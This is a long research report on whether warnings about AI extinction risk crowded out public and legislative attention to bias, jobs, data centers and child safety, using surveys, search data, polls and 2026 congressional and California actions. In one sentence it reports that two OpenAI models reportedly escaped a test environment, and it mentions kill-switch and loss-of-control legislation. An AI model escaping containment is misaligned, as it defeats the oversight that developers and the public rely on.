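The same difference appears among AI researchers. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey of more than 4,000 of them in over 90 countries. Only 3% named existential risk as their greatest worry in response to an open question that allowed one answer. This survey and the earlier one, in which more than half of 1,580 AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or something similarly bad, can both be right. A researcher may think there is a 10% chance of disaster in some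 future decade and still worry more about misinformation today, and a single-answer question would record only the worry about misinformation.

People may also prioritize a danger for reasons other than its severity. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, suggests that decision-makers might want to focus on severe risks that they can reduce with the tools they have. By that reasoning, someone who thinks extinction would be far worse than a moderate danger could still sensibly put the moderate danger first if it is easy to reduce.

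None of these surveys tests displacement, though, because none varied what people had read before they chose. They show which danger people pick when they can pick only one, but not whether a month of extinction warnings would have changed that choice. To test that, researchers would have to combine the two methods by randomly assigning headlines, as Hoes and Gilardi did, and then asking people to divide a sum of money or an hour of reading among AI's dangers and some unrelated subjects. Recording which articles people then opened would be better still, because it would measure attention directly instead of asking about worry.

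### From private worry to an agenda

Trippenbach and colleagues propose a strategy that depends on spillover, in which campaigners mobilize people around jobs and children to create demand for rules that would also reduce catastrophic risk. In the first round of the Engagious focus groups, participants supported all six policies they heard about, including government testing of AI systems and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. If that holds for the wider public, people who fear extinction can find support for these policies among those who don't share the fear. But they also need politicians to treat the policies as urgent, and voters can favor a kill switch without basing their vote on it.

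Concern about AI has not put it high on the public agenda. In the five-country survey, people who said they were concerned about particular effects of AI ranked it as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. A politician who looked only at their concern would overestimate how much attention voters gave AI.

An average of everyone's opinion gives each person equal weight, but a few hundred editors, committee chairs and grant officers have far more influence over which AI danger gets attention. An editor could remain just as worried about bias and still cancel an article on it because the page was full. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes carefully describes the finding as showing that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present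 problems."

Arvind Narayanan, who gave up the distraction argument, distinguishes distraction of individuals from distraction of the advocacy coalitions that influence policy. He thinks neither has happened, but the experiments are evidence only about individuals. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise says the experiments leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It contrasts them with the argument of Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. This could happen even if voters stayed just as worried about those harms.

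Steady worry matters to campaigners because it means their supporters have not changed their minds. In June 2020, about as many people in Britain were worried about climate change as a year earlier, but the topic's share of conversation on Twitter had fallen by more than half. A campaigner against biased hiring could be in the same position during a scare about extinction from AI. Her audience would still agree with her, but its attention would be harder to get, and repeating that bias is serious would not help much because people already think so.

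## Whether surges of extinction warnings pushed other AI concerns out of public attention

Warnings that AI could cause human extinction have reached a mass audience twice, in spring 2023 and in September 2026. If they drew attention away from other AI concerns, people should have searched less for algorithmic bias than they otherwise would have, and foundations should eventually have given less to the groups that fight it. The 2023 data show little of this. The 2026 data are too thin to tell, and the poll whose results look most like a reaction to that year's warnings almost certainly ended before the warnings began.

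### The warnings of spring 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most powerful model, on March 14, 2023. Eight days later the Future of Life Institute published its open letter calling for a pause. On March 29 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who had warned about AI for years, argued in *Time* magazine that the world should shut down AI development. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in early May. On May 30 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement on extinction risk signed by Hinton and by the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

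The complaint that the extinction warnings were a distraction spread in June. Late that year, Grunewald pointed out that people on both sides were making confident claims without checking them. He works in AI governance and places himself closer to those who worry about extinction, so he had some stake in the answer. Swoboda and colleagues later used his argument about attention.

Grunewald looked at Google searches for four subjects, five AI ethics advocates and five AI ethics organizations. Interest in 11 of these 14 topics was higher after the warnings than between the release of ChatGPT and the warnings. But interest in AI was growing overall, so the warnings could still have drawn some attention away from these topics.

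He therefore tried to isolate the effect of interest in extinction risk, using search data from January 2022 onward. He assumed that general interest in AI influences searches about both extinction and other topics, such as bias, and removed that shared influence. He treated any remaining link as the effect of extinction searches on searches about the other topic. The table gives some of his estimates of how much searches about each topic change when searches about extinction risk rise by one standard deviation. The changes are also in standard deviations, a measure of how much each topic's searches normally vary.

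| Search topic | Change after the warnings | Estimated effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | +1.3 | −0.3 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| AI ethics | +1.0 | −0.1 | −0.24 to −0.02 |
| Algorithmic bias | +0.5 | +0.2 | −0.03 to +0.39 |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | −0.5 | +0.1 | −0.16 to +0.30 |
| Joy Buolamwini | +0.3 | −0.1 | −0.24 to +0.13 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.06 to +0.49 |
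| Emily Bender | −0.1 | +0.4 | +0.20 to +0.59 |

An effect of 0.3 is modest. It would move a topic from its median week to about the 62nd percentile of its weeks.

Copyright is the best case for displacement. On Grunewald's estimate, if searches about extinction rose by two standard deviations, searches for copyright would be 0.6 standard deviations lower than they would have been without the warnings. They actually rose by 1.3, so on this estimate they would have risen by 1.9 without the warnings. Copyright could therefore have lost attention to extinction even in a year when more people than ever were searching for it. However, Grunewald considers this result fairly uninformative because most searches for copyright have nothing to do with AI.

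By contrast, interest in extinction apparently led more people to look up Bender, a linguist who criticizes inflated claims about language models. Searches for her still fell slightly overall.

The estimated effect is indistinguishable from zero for ten of the 14 topics. It is clearly negative for two subjects, copyright and AI ethics, and clearly positive for a critic and a campaign group. One possible reason is that reporters covering an extinction warning ask a critic to respond, and readers then look up the critic. If so, the warnings made some critics better known without making people more curious about the harms they work on. Four topics are too few to establish this, and the estimate for algorithmic bias, though indistinguishable from zero, is positive.

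All of these estimates assume that nothing except general interest in AI influences both searches about extinction and searches about the other topic. Grunewald himself calls this assumption inaccurate. For example, a television documentary that led viewers to look up both extinction and bias would violate it.

Grunewald checked the model by testing whether interest in extinction also raised interest in people who warn about it. It mostly did, but the results are less reassuring than he suggests. The effect on searches for Yudkowsky, who wrote one of the main warnings, was only 0.1, a third of the effect on searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that fights bias. The effect was slightly negative for Paul Christiano, who is also known for work on catastrophic risk. Extinction warnings should raise interest in Yudkowsky more than in the League, so the model's estimates probably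 reflect something else as well.

### Followers, grants and a summit

Grunewald also counted Twitter followers and found that advocates of AI ethics gained them at least as fast during and after the warnings as before. Follower counts for Meredith Whittaker, Arvind Narayanan and Bender each jumped around that time. But people can follow someone new without unfollowing anyone else, so follower counts are poor evidence of whether attention is limited.

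Grants are a harder test, because a foundation's money is limited. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years (about $114,000 a year). In August 2023, after the warnings, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years (about $443,000 a year). Ford's support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, which the computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded, rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. On November 1, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms, but they didn't say over how many years.

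These groups were clearly not running out of money. But foundations can take many months to approve a grant, so a change in their priorities might not have shown up by the end of 2023. Grunewald couldn't tell whether two grants from the MacArthur Foundation came before or after the warnings. Foundations may also have given more because ChatGPT had made AI a pressing subject, in which case the grants would have grown with or without the warnings.

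He found one piece of evidence for displacement. At the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risks dealt with subjects related to extinction, and the fourth covered democracy, civil rights, fairness and equality together. The organizers said other international and domestic bodies were already handling those problems. That is a reasonable way to divide the work, but people concerned about bias still got a quarter of the discussion of risks at the year's most prominent meeting on AI. Displacement was more likely at a meeting devoted to AI than among people who search Google.

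Grunewald also considered whether climate change had distracted environmentalists from air pollution, which contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide. Santosh Harish, an expert on air pollution, thought it had not, because rich countries had partly controlled their air pollution before they took up climate change and poor countries never forgot about it. Death rates from air pollution have fallen in richer countries. But Grunewald recognized that they might have fallen faster if climate change had received less attention, so the decline is weak evidence that there was no distraction.

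### Opinion pages in Sweden

A count of newspaper articles tests the displacement view more directly than searches do, because editors have to choose what to print. In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) studied opinion pieces in leading Swedish newspapers from January 2000 to October 25, 2023. They found 318 that mentioned AI and kept the 74 that focused on it. Three researchers sorted these by whether the main argument concerned a short-term risk (a concrete, present-day problem), a long-term risk (a hypothetical scenario or a threat to humanity's existence) or no risk.

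Over the whole period, 31 articles were about short-term risks, 11 about long-term risks and 32 about neither. The number of articles grew quickly from January 2023, soon after ChatGPT came out. Articles on short-term risks increased the most, and those on long-term risks increased more modestly.

In these opinion pages, concern about extinction grew alongside concern about present harms but remained much smaller. Many critics had a different impression in 2023. Bruinsma and colleagues write in their introduction that much media attention had turned to long-term risks since the pause letter, but the Swedish articles they studied don't support that.

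Two of the articles suggest how coverage of one concern can lead to coverage of the other. On February 18, 2023, *Göteborgs-Posten* ran a piece accusing leading AI companies of playing Russian roulette with humanity. Six days later it ran another, titled (in translation) "Scaremongering about AI hides the real problems." The second seems to have been a reply to the first. If so, the newspaper covered present harms because of the argument that extinction warnings distract from them. Moa Johansson, a coauthor of the Swedish study, cowrote the second article, so a colleague classified it to avoid a conflict of interest.

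Academics wrote eight of the 11 pieces on long-term risk, and politicians wrote none. Four were by the same mathematician. With numbers this small, one prolific writer can change the balance of the debate. The study also compares the periods before and after ChatGPT, rather than before and after the extinction warnings, so it can't separate the effects of the two. Opinion pieces also don't show what reporters covered on the front page. And because the researchers counted only articles about AI, their data can't show whether the new pieces took space from Sweden's economy, the war in Ukraine or something trivial.

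### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon announced in a post on X on September 8, 2026, that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), and said the two companies were more focused on beating each other than on acting responsibly. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had quit two months before his first shares would have vested. He therefore had nothing to gain from making Anthropic's technology sound powerful just before the company sold shares to the public.

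The post had drawn more than 110 million views by the next day, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Forlini (2026) reported over 150 million by the afternoon of September 10. Two of Coxon's former colleagues, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, supported his account, as Evan Hubinger had. Politicians in the United States and Britain responded within about 48 hours.

Warnings similar to Coxon's post had attracted far less interest. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares it with a post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024 complaining that safety had lost out to "shiny products." Leike's post got 6.1 million views. When Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, about a million people saw his post warning that the world was in peril within 48 hours. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed a letter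 asking the government to support ways of pacing AI development, after two OpenAI models reportedly escaped a test environment.

Lichtenberg's explanation is that Americans had meanwhile turned against AI for other reasons. When Hinton left Google in 2023, data centers were not a political issue, and most people found AI astonishing. In polls, opinion on data centers shifted from an even three-way split to majority opposition in February and March 2026. Local opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first quarter of that year. Over the summer, the Republican governor of Texas and the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, who had both welcomed the industry, moved to pause or restrict construction.

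If Lichtenberg is right, concern about AI's present harms increased attention to extinction, the direction of spillover that researchers have studied least. On this account, people who already resented AI companies over their electricity bills were ready to hear that the companies were reckless. This is plausible, but a handful of episodes can't establish it because they differed in many other ways. For example, Hubinger's public support made Coxon's claim harder to dismiss, and AI systems had become far more capable since 2024.

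Luck may also have mattered. Lichtenberg describes Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's idea of an "availability cascade," in which a belief seems more plausible the more often people encounter it, and each person who repeats it makes others more likely to do so. A small early advantage, such as a repost by a popular account, can start a cascade, and the process works equally well for true and false claims. A cascade also concentrates attention on one subject for a while, so the post was probably most likely to displace other AI concerns in its first few days, when X users could hardly avoid it.

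The view counts don't show whether articles on bias, deepfakes or chatbots for children became rarer in the week of September 8, and the data that would show this are missing. Those data would be daily counts of stories on each danger from the same outlets, before and after the post, or search data like those Grunewald used for 2023.

Coverage of Coxon's post hints that different AI dangers were sometimes reported together. Lichtenberg's article is about an extinction warning, but much of it covers data centers and electricity prices. The Axios article on the extinction debate ends by noting that Americans were already becoming more negative about AI because of jobs, power bills and data centers. However, two articles are too few to generalize from, and neither discusses bias in hiring or policing.

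### Jobs and data centers in the polls

A week after Coxon's post, Gallup reported that 27% of American workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven percentage points in a year (Saad, 2026, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*). The timing makes it look as if fear of extinction had spilled over into fear about jobs.

However, the workers almost certainly answered at least two weeks before Coxon posted anything. The question belongs to a survey on work and education that Gallup conducts every August, and Gallup (2026) held that year's interviews from August 3 to 24. The workers could have been reacting to the July letter or the models that escaped, but not to the September warnings.

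The rise is also less certain than it sounds. The August survey included 507 employed adults, with a margin of error of up to six points. If the 2025 sample was about as large, sampling error alone could produce a change of about seven points between figures like 20% and 27%. Fear of losing work to technology probably rose, but perhaps by much less than seven points.

Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) also found that 79% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025. The share who thought AI does more harm than good rose from 31% to 39%, and from 36% to 47% among adults under 30. Gallup published these results before Coxon's post too, so concern about jobs was already growing when the warnings came. A higher level of concern in late 2026 than in 2025 would not by itself show that the warnings had contributed.

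The same survey question about obsolete jobs gives a rough check on the 2023 surge. *Fear of being made obsolete grips college-educated US workers* (The Star, 2023) reports that 15% of workers were worried in 2021 and 22% in 2023, with nearly all of the increase coming from workers with college degrees. Gallup conducted the 2023 interviews from August 1 to 23, about two months after the extinction statement. The increase is hard to reconcile with a large loss of concern about jobs after the first wave of warnings. But ChatGPT came out between the two polls and gave people who write for a living an obvious reason to worry. Without a poll from February 2023, there is no way to tell whether fear of job loss dipped during the warnings and then recovered.

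Opposition to data centers also came before the 2026 warnings. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reported that in May, seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data center in their area, and 48% were strongly opposed. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey that Lichtenberg cites, 77% worried that data centers would raise their electricity rates. On November 2, EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reported a poll in which 72% opposed a data center in their community.

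These figures show no sign that the extinction warnings made people care less about data centers. But the comparison is loose, because pollsters word the question differently and a newspaper may report in November what people said in September. People could also have kept opposing data centers while paying less attention to them.

Two surveys from October 2026 are of limited use here. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reported that 64% of Americans held that view in a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research center at the University of Chicago. The Associated Press' 2026 piece of the same title adds that worries about AI cross party lines. Someone can think AI is developing too fast because it might kill everyone or because it might take their job, so even a large increase in the 64% figure would not show which concern had grown.

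The other survey, from Chapman University, asked Americans about a long list of fears. According to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026), they were more afraid of what AI might do to politics or the economy than of climate change, cyberterrorism or running short of money. The October 20 publication date doesn't show when the interviews took place, so the survey can't be treated as a response to the warnings. If people answered after September 8, fears about AI's effects on everyday life were still strong at the height of the extinction scare.

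Polls that asked the same question shortly before and shortly after September 8 are missing for children's safety and bias. Apart from jobs, these are the concerns that critics most often say extinction talk crowds out. Jobs and data centers affect many voters directly, so they may hold public attention better than a problem such as biased hiring software, which most people will never knowingly encounter.

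### AI among the country's problems

Whether or not concerns about AI's dangers displaced one another, they took up very little of the public agenda in 2026. Gallup's monthly "most important problem" poll counts AI mainly under "advancement of computers/technology," which no more than 1% of respondents named in any month from December 2025 to September 2026 (Gallup, 2026, and later releases). Respondents can name more than one problem, so the figures add up to more than 100%. The table gives Gallup's percentages for the summer.

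| Problem named | June | July | August | September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any economic problem | 36 | 28 | 38 | 31 |
| Unemployment or jobs | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| The government or poor leadership | 26 | 28 | 25 | 30 |
| Immigration | 9 | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| War in the Middle East | 4 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Advancement of computers or technology | under 0.5 | under 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

Gallup began its September interviews on September 1. Its September polls in recent years have lasted about two weeks, so some people probably answered before Coxon's post and others after it. The September figure would therefore reflect only part of any sudden change in opinion.

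The share of people naming economic problems fell by seven points between August and September, but AI can't have taken their place, because the share naming technology stayed at 1%. More people named the government and the war instead. The economic share had also dropped by eight points in July and then risen by ten, so changes of this size are normal.

Such a small figure can't show whether AI risks displace one another. In a poll of 1,000 people, 1% is about ten respondents. If half of them had switched their worry from deepfakes to extinction, Gallup's figure would have stayed the same. Gallup may also count some answers about AI in other categories, such as "AI is taking our jobs" under unemployment.

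AI was not a leading election issue either. In April, 6% of senior congressional staff surveyed for Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) expected AI or data centers to be among voters' top three issues in the midterms, while 93% chose the cost of living. Seven weeks after Coxon's post, Gallup's ranking of the issues that mattered most to voters put the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran first (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*). A poll by the Associated Press and NORC, as described by EconoTimes, also put the economy and living costs well ahead of AI.

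So even after a post with 170 million views, AI remained far below voters' top concerns. One explanation is that many people saw the post and felt alarmed, then returned to everyday worries such as rent. Another is that view counts exaggerate how many people paid attention, since they include people who scroll past a post and can count the same person several times. Forlini complained that Coxon had left the public anxious without telling anyone what to do, which suggests a third explanation. People may not name something as the country's most important problem if they can't imagine the government solving it.

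The low ranking shows that most of the attention that AI concerns could have gained was still on subjects unrelated to AI, so attention to extinction could have grown without displacing concerns about bias or job loss. But it doesn't show that the attention came from those unrelated subjects. Someone who spent ten minutes reading about Coxon on September 9 might otherwise have read about the war with Iran or a chatbot that harmed a child, or read nothing at all.

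It is also unclear what the extinction warnings displaced during the 2023 surge. Economic problems made up 33% of answers to Gallup's question in March 2023, 29% in April and 32% in both May and June, so the warnings didn't push the economy off the public's agenda for long, if at all. To find out what they did displace, a researcher would have to count every story on the front pages of a fixed group of newspapers that spring, including stories unrelated to AI.

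## Whether lawmakers drop one AI concern when they take up another

Lawmakers leave a fuller record of their attention than the public does, because they give speeches, post statements and introduce bills under their own names. On that record, they have mostly added new AI concerns without dropping old ones. Even in September 2026, when extinction warnings were widely reported, the AI bill House leaders brought to the floor was about data centers. Binding rules on several AI dangers stalled in Congress that year, but disagreement over their content explains this better than competition for lawmakers' attention.

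### Congress on Twitter before ChatGPT

Schiff (2024) compared about 4.9 million public tweets that used the hashtag #AI with 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress from 2017 to 2019 (*Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*). Schiff used keyword lists to identify whether a tweet discussed ethics (including bias, inequality and safety), innovation or competition with other countries. One tweet could count under several themes.

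In a week when public tweeting about AI was one standard deviation higher, members of Congress posted about 1.5 more AI tweets than their usual 6.7, an increase of 22%. Their tweets about innovation increased by 20% and their tweets about ethics by 13%, though the increase for ethics was not statistically significant. Schiff concludes that the public influences Congress's attention to AI in general and to its economic side, but has no special influence on attention to its ethics.

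The difference between ethics and innovation is less certain than that conclusion suggests. Judging by the published P values, the estimate was 0.46 extra tweets a week for innovation, give or take about 0.19, and 0.26 for ethics, give or take about 0.18. A gap that small could easily be chance, so Congress may have responded to public talk about ethics just as much as to talk about innovation. The method also can't rule out that some outside event prompted both the public and Congress to tweet.

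The members' own tweets are more useful for testing displacement. At the start of 2017 almost none of their AI tweets mentioned ethics, and by the end of 2019 about half did. The share mentioning competition with other countries, mainly China, grew from almost nothing to about a quarter. The share mentioning innovation did not fall comparably. So members took up AI ethics and the rivalry with China without dropping AI's economic promise, though this was easier because a single tweet could cover all three.

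These results are dated. At the time, members were posting only a handful of AI tweets a week, and Schiff did not measure catastrophic risk separately. Since then, ChatGPT has made AI familiar to voters, and members have electoral reasons to talk about it. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite an NBC exit poll from the midterm elections in which most voters said that AI and data centers had strongly influenced their vote. The pollsters asked about AI directly, so the result is compatible with polls in which AI ranked far below the economy.

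### Job loss and other AI subjects in 33 parliaments

The largest study of what lawmakers say about AI covers more recent years. In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) collected 1,514,950 speeches given between January 2023 and April 2026 in 33 national parliaments, including the US House of Representatives. They searched the speeches for words related to AI and automation, then used a language model to identify which of the matching speeches were about work. The model agreed with a human coder on 97.8% of a sample of 538 speeches.

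AI speeches rose from 1.06% of all speeches in 2023 to 1.70% in early 2026, and the share of AI speeches that dealt with work rose from 18.0% to 33.8%. AI speeches that did not deal with work also rose, from about 0.87% to 1.13% of all speeches, so the growing share for work does not by itself show that it displaced other AI subjects.

| Share of all speeches | 2023 | January–April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
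| AI and work | 0.19% | 0.57% |
| AI without work | 0.87% | 1.13% |
| All AI | 1.06% | 1.70% |

Speeches about AI and work tripled as a share of parliamentary debate, and speeches about other AI subjects grew by about 29%. AI therefore gained time from unrelated subjects. The spillover view predicts this pattern, but ChatGPT and its successors could also have caused it. The 29% figure covers every AI subject other than work, including deepfakes, extinction and chips, so one of them could have shrunk while the total grew. It also includes some speeches that the broad keyword search picked up by mistake.

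Loss of jobs or income made up 53.1% of the content in which lawmakers described AI as a threat to work. Control of workers by software accounted for 19.5%, falling behind in the AI economy for 14.8% and gaps in skills for 12.5%. These figures come from an exploratory analysis that grouped short summaries written by the language model. They cover only speeches about AI and work, so they don't show how much of all parliamentary talk about AI's dangers concerned job loss.

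The remedies lawmakers discussed did not closely match these worries. Of the calls for regulation in the same speeches, the largest share (36.1%) concerned copyright and protecting creative work and the media. Safeguards against job displacement made up 27.2%, and rules on using software to manage workers only 13.0%. Chueri and Törnberg describe copyright as an old concern that generative AI has revived. Copyright already had laws and organized supporters, which fits the timing view's emphasis on ready proposals.

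Concern about present harms also competed more obviously with enthusiasm for economic growth than with concern about extinction. Investment in AI and support for adopting it made up 55.2% of all the responses lawmakers proposed, compared with 21.8% for regulation or restriction and 2.3% for compensating workers. A union that wants stronger rules on workplace AI, for example, is competing mainly with that enthusiasm for growth.

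### How many members of Congress talk about catastrophe

A January 2026 survey used AI models to research the public statements of every member of Congress. It identified about 20 members who took seriously the prospect of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, and roughly a third of those worried mainly about losing a race with China. For 151 members, the search found no substantial statements about AI.

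In November, *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?* (Amram, 2026) counted 42 senators and 120 House members in the next Congress who had made statements taking catastrophic risk seriously. That is 42% of the Senate and about 28% of the House.

The number of members who talk about catastrophe almost certainly grew during 2026, given how many spoke up in September. But the difference between the two counts, 20 and 162, doesn't measure that growth. The January survey counted members who seemed to expect very powerful AI, while Amram counted everyone who received one of the top two grades on a different scale. The November election also changed who was counted.

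Both surveys relied on language models to find and judge quotations. Human checks of the January survey found few invented quotations, but its scores were noisy. For the later count, Amram had Anthropic's model Claude grade every member, then checked almost all the senators and fewer of the House members, so the Senate figure is more reliable. The count is also cumulative, so a senator who warned about extinction once in September and never mentioned it again could still be among the 42.

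There is no matching count of these members' statements about present harms, so the surveys can't show whether they talk less about bias or children's safety than before. Senator Bernie Sanders, the best-known of them, clearly hasn't narrowed his interests. In October 2025, he released a report warning that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs within a decade. In March 2026, he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to halt construction of new AI data centers, and in September he announced the proposed ban on superintelligence. But Sanders has long criticized large companies and can use any of these dangers to support that criticism. Members less interested in AI may make one speech about it and then move on.

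To answer the question properly, a researcher would have to record how often each member mentioned each danger every month, then compare members who began warning about catastrophe in September with similar members who did not. If the first group afterward talked less about deepfakes or jobs than the second, that would be evidence of displacement.

### Deepfakes and destruction at one roundtable

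On April 16, 2026, a subcommittee of the House Oversight Committee held a roundtable on AI with executives and academics. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), an article republished by the office of Rep. Dave Min, describes what members asked. James Walkinshaw, a Democrat, was alarmed that federal workers might be giving sensitive data to chatbots. William Timmons, a Republican, asked whether the law should stop AI systems from using a person's likeness in pornographic images. Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, brought up the use of AI in the war with Iran and the energy AI consumes. Eli Crane, a Republican, asked whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction."

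Anthropic had recently restricted access to its Mythos model because of the model's hacking ability, which worried many members. Other members still asked about deepfakes and electricity. Robert Atkinson, who runs a technology think tank, told the members he didn't think AI would kill everyone, but he wanted the government to fund safety research.

Concerns can easily coexist at a roundtable, because each member can ask about a different danger and nobody has to vote. But time was limited, and a meeting devoted to AI is one of the places where displacement is most likely. It's unclear from the article how long the members spent on each subject, so Crane's question may have shortened the discussion of deepfakes. But deepfakes stayed on the agenda, contrary to a strict version of the displacement view.

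### Congress after the September warnings

Coxon posted his warning on a Tuesday, and by that Friday dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026). Most were Democrats, but Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, promoted a bill he had written with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, that would require developers to build a "kill switch" into AI systems. Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a select committee that would deal only with AI.

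Congressional leaders showed little urgency. The House had only four working days left before the election, and Speaker Mike Johnson planned to use some of that time for a narrow bill on data centers. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (September 28, 2026) described a "relatively toothless" measure on the electricity costs AI imposes on consumers as the only action Congress could plausibly take before the election.

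At the height of the extinction scare, scarce floor time went to a bill about a present harm, high electricity prices. These prices affect voters directly, and the proposal was modest enough for Republican leaders to support. The timing view explains this well, since the bill was finished and had the leaders' backing, while more alarming subjects had neither a text everyone could accept nor a promise of a vote. But Johnson might have scheduled the bill without the warnings about extinction, so it doesn't show that those warnings helped people facing high electricity prices.

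Supporters of AI safety bills tried to save time in the Senate by requesting unanimous consent, which passes a bill without a long debate unless a senator objects. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to request it on September 16 for a bill requiring a kill switch that companies would control. He told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, that any other AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterms. Anadolu Agency reported the next day that his attempt had failed (*US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026).

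Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, had the same experience with another AI safety bill. A Republican objection blocked it, while two of his other bills, on health care cybersecurity and customer service at the tax agency, passed the Senate (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

These bills failed because somebody opposed them, not because another AI danger took their place. A shortage of floor time alone can't explain the failures, since unanimous consent takes very little of it and the Senate had time for Warner's other bills. But limited time made the opposition effective, because overcoming an objection can take days of debate and the Senate had few left before the election.

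Committees didn't get further. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate commerce committee, was negotiating a broader AI safety bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described their bill as still the most likely route to action that year, but reported that senators disagreed about how far it should go. By September 29 the talks had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Cruz said that any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session between the election and the start of the new Congress.

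One senior House Democrat, who spoke anonymously to Solender, thought Coxon was wrong but supported a select committee on AI because it would be "a waste" for the member's own staff to learn the subject when a panel could do so for them. A select committee would expand Congress's capacity to deal with AI. It would also bring together dangers that now go to separate committees, so extinction and bias could compete for the same hearings. If other committees then left AI to the panel, this competition could matter more than the extra capacity.

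### California in the same month

California enacted laws on many AI concerns while Congress was stalled. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists what Governor Newsom signed that month. Early in September he approved state systems for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors. He then signed 13 bills on children's online safety, one of which requires companion chatbots to have crisis protocols and parental controls. On September 21 he signed seven bills on data centers' energy and water use. On September 30 he signed 13 more AI bills, including one that prohibits employers from relying on AI alone to decide whether to discipline or fire workers.

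The extinction warnings did not stop a government from acting on children, electricity or work. But this is weaker evidence than it seems that AI concerns don't compete for lawmakers' attention. The legislature had finished its session at the end of August, before Coxon's post, so the competition for committee and floor time was already over. Newsom only had to read and sign the bills, and he could sign 13 in a day. He also vetoed several bills that labor unions supported, including one to restrict the replacement of mental health workers with AI. Employers' objections and cost are more likely reasons for such vetoes than a sudden preoccupation with extinction.

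The September laws are therefore evidence against immediate displacement. If work on catastrophic risk left aides less time to draft other bills, the effect would appear later, with California's legislators introducing fewer bills on present harms in 2027.

### Packages of AI measures

Members of Congress often negotiate several AI measures as a package. In 2026 they kept returning to preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws. Many technology companies wanted it so they would not have to follow different rules in different states.

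*White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Trump administration was offering Congress a trade in June. If Congress blocked state AI laws, the administration would accept federal age verification, the Kids Online Safety Act and the NO FAKES Act, which covers unauthorized digital copies of people's voices and likenesses. That month, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft AI law that would override state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI."

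By September, senators were discussing preemption alongside different rules. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), their draft would have given AI companies a duty of care (a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm) and let the government block unsafe models. In October, Anthropic circulated its own draft. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that this draft would require outside evaluators to assess the most advanced models and report imminent risks within 72 hours. The government could ask a court to block a model only if it created an imminent and foreseeable risk that a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage.

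| Proposal in 2026 | What it combined with preemption |
|---|---|
| White House offer, June | Children's online safety, digital copies of people, age verification |
| Obernolte–Trahan draft, June | A federal framework for AI |
| Senate negotiators' draft, September | A duty of care and power to block unsafe models |
| Anthropic's draft, October | Outside evaluation and limited power to block dangerous models |

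The sequence resembles Kingdon's idea that advocates keep a solution ready and attach it to whatever problem is getting attention. Supporters of preemption could pair it with child safety in June and with rules on dangerous models in September. The warnings about extinction may have changed what supporters had to offer in return for preemption, although the two proposals came from different people with different aims.

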